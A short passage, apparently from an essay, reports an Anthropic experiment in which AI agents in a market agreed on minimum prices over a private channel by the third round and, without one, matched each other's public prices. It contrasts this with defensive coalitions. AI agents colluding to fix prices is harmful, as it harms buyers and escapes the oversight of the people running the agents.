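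The same agents colluded easily on prices. When Anthropic put three to eight of them in a market and let them talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a private channel, they matched each other's public prices to the penny. Each seller could see at once if another undercut it and respond in the next round. Members of a defensive coalition can rarely watch each other so closely.
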